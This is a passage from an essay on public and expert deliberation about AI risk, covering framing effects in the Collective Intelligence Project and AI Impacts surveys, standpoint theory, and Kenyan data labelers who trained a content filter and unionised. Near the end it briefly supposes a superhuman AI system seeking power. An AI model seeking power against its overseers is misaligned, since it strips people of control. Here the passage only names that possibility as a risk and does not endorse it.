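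Expert witnesses also raise the second difficulty, that whoever arranges an exercise strongly influences the result. An organiser who calls Bengio first and LeCun second may get a different recommendation from one who does the reverse. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that Americans "categorically reject" an unregulated market in AI, partly because an ending about letting AI run wild ranked last. Few people who favour light regulation would describe it that way, and the organisers would have learned more from an ending written by one of them.

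The framing of a question affects experts' answers as well as those of public panels. AI Impacts found that naming a cause of extinction doubled the experts' median estimate. Organisers can reduce this effect by having opponents write the briefing material together, or by giving different groups different versions and reporting how much the answers change. They could also let a panel spend its first session rewriting the question. Rewriting takes time and makes the results hard to compare with others, so a sponsor who wants to compare this year's number with last year's has a reason to refuse.

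For a standpoint theorist, even a well-run panel of this kind may not have a standpoint. Harding, Collins and Wylie never claimed that a cross-section of the public has one. A representative sample brings in a society's prevailing assumptions in proportion to the number of people who hold them, which Harding would not want. The 1,000 Americans voted alone on a website and worked nothing out together. The UN panel's members worked together for three months, but as AI experts from many countries rather than as people with a common position in a system of power.

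Data workers in Nairobi come closer to having a standpoint in the theory's sense, because they share a position at the bottom of the industry and organised after comparing their experiences. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had used a contractor in Kenya whose workers labelled descriptions of violence and abuse to train a filter to recognise them. Three of the workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or about two minutes each at the upper end. The contractor said the number was 70. That May, more than 150 people who had done such work for contractors serving Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union.

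Data labelers also have knowledge that bears on the risk. A forecaster who expects filters to stop people from getting help with a biological weapon is relying on labels like theirs, and they can report how often they guessed, which instructions made no sense, and what they did when two categories overlapped. They have no evident advantage in judging whether a superhuman system would seek power. Neither the Collective Intelligence Project, which recruited to match the census, nor the UN, which recruited for expertise in AI, sought them out.
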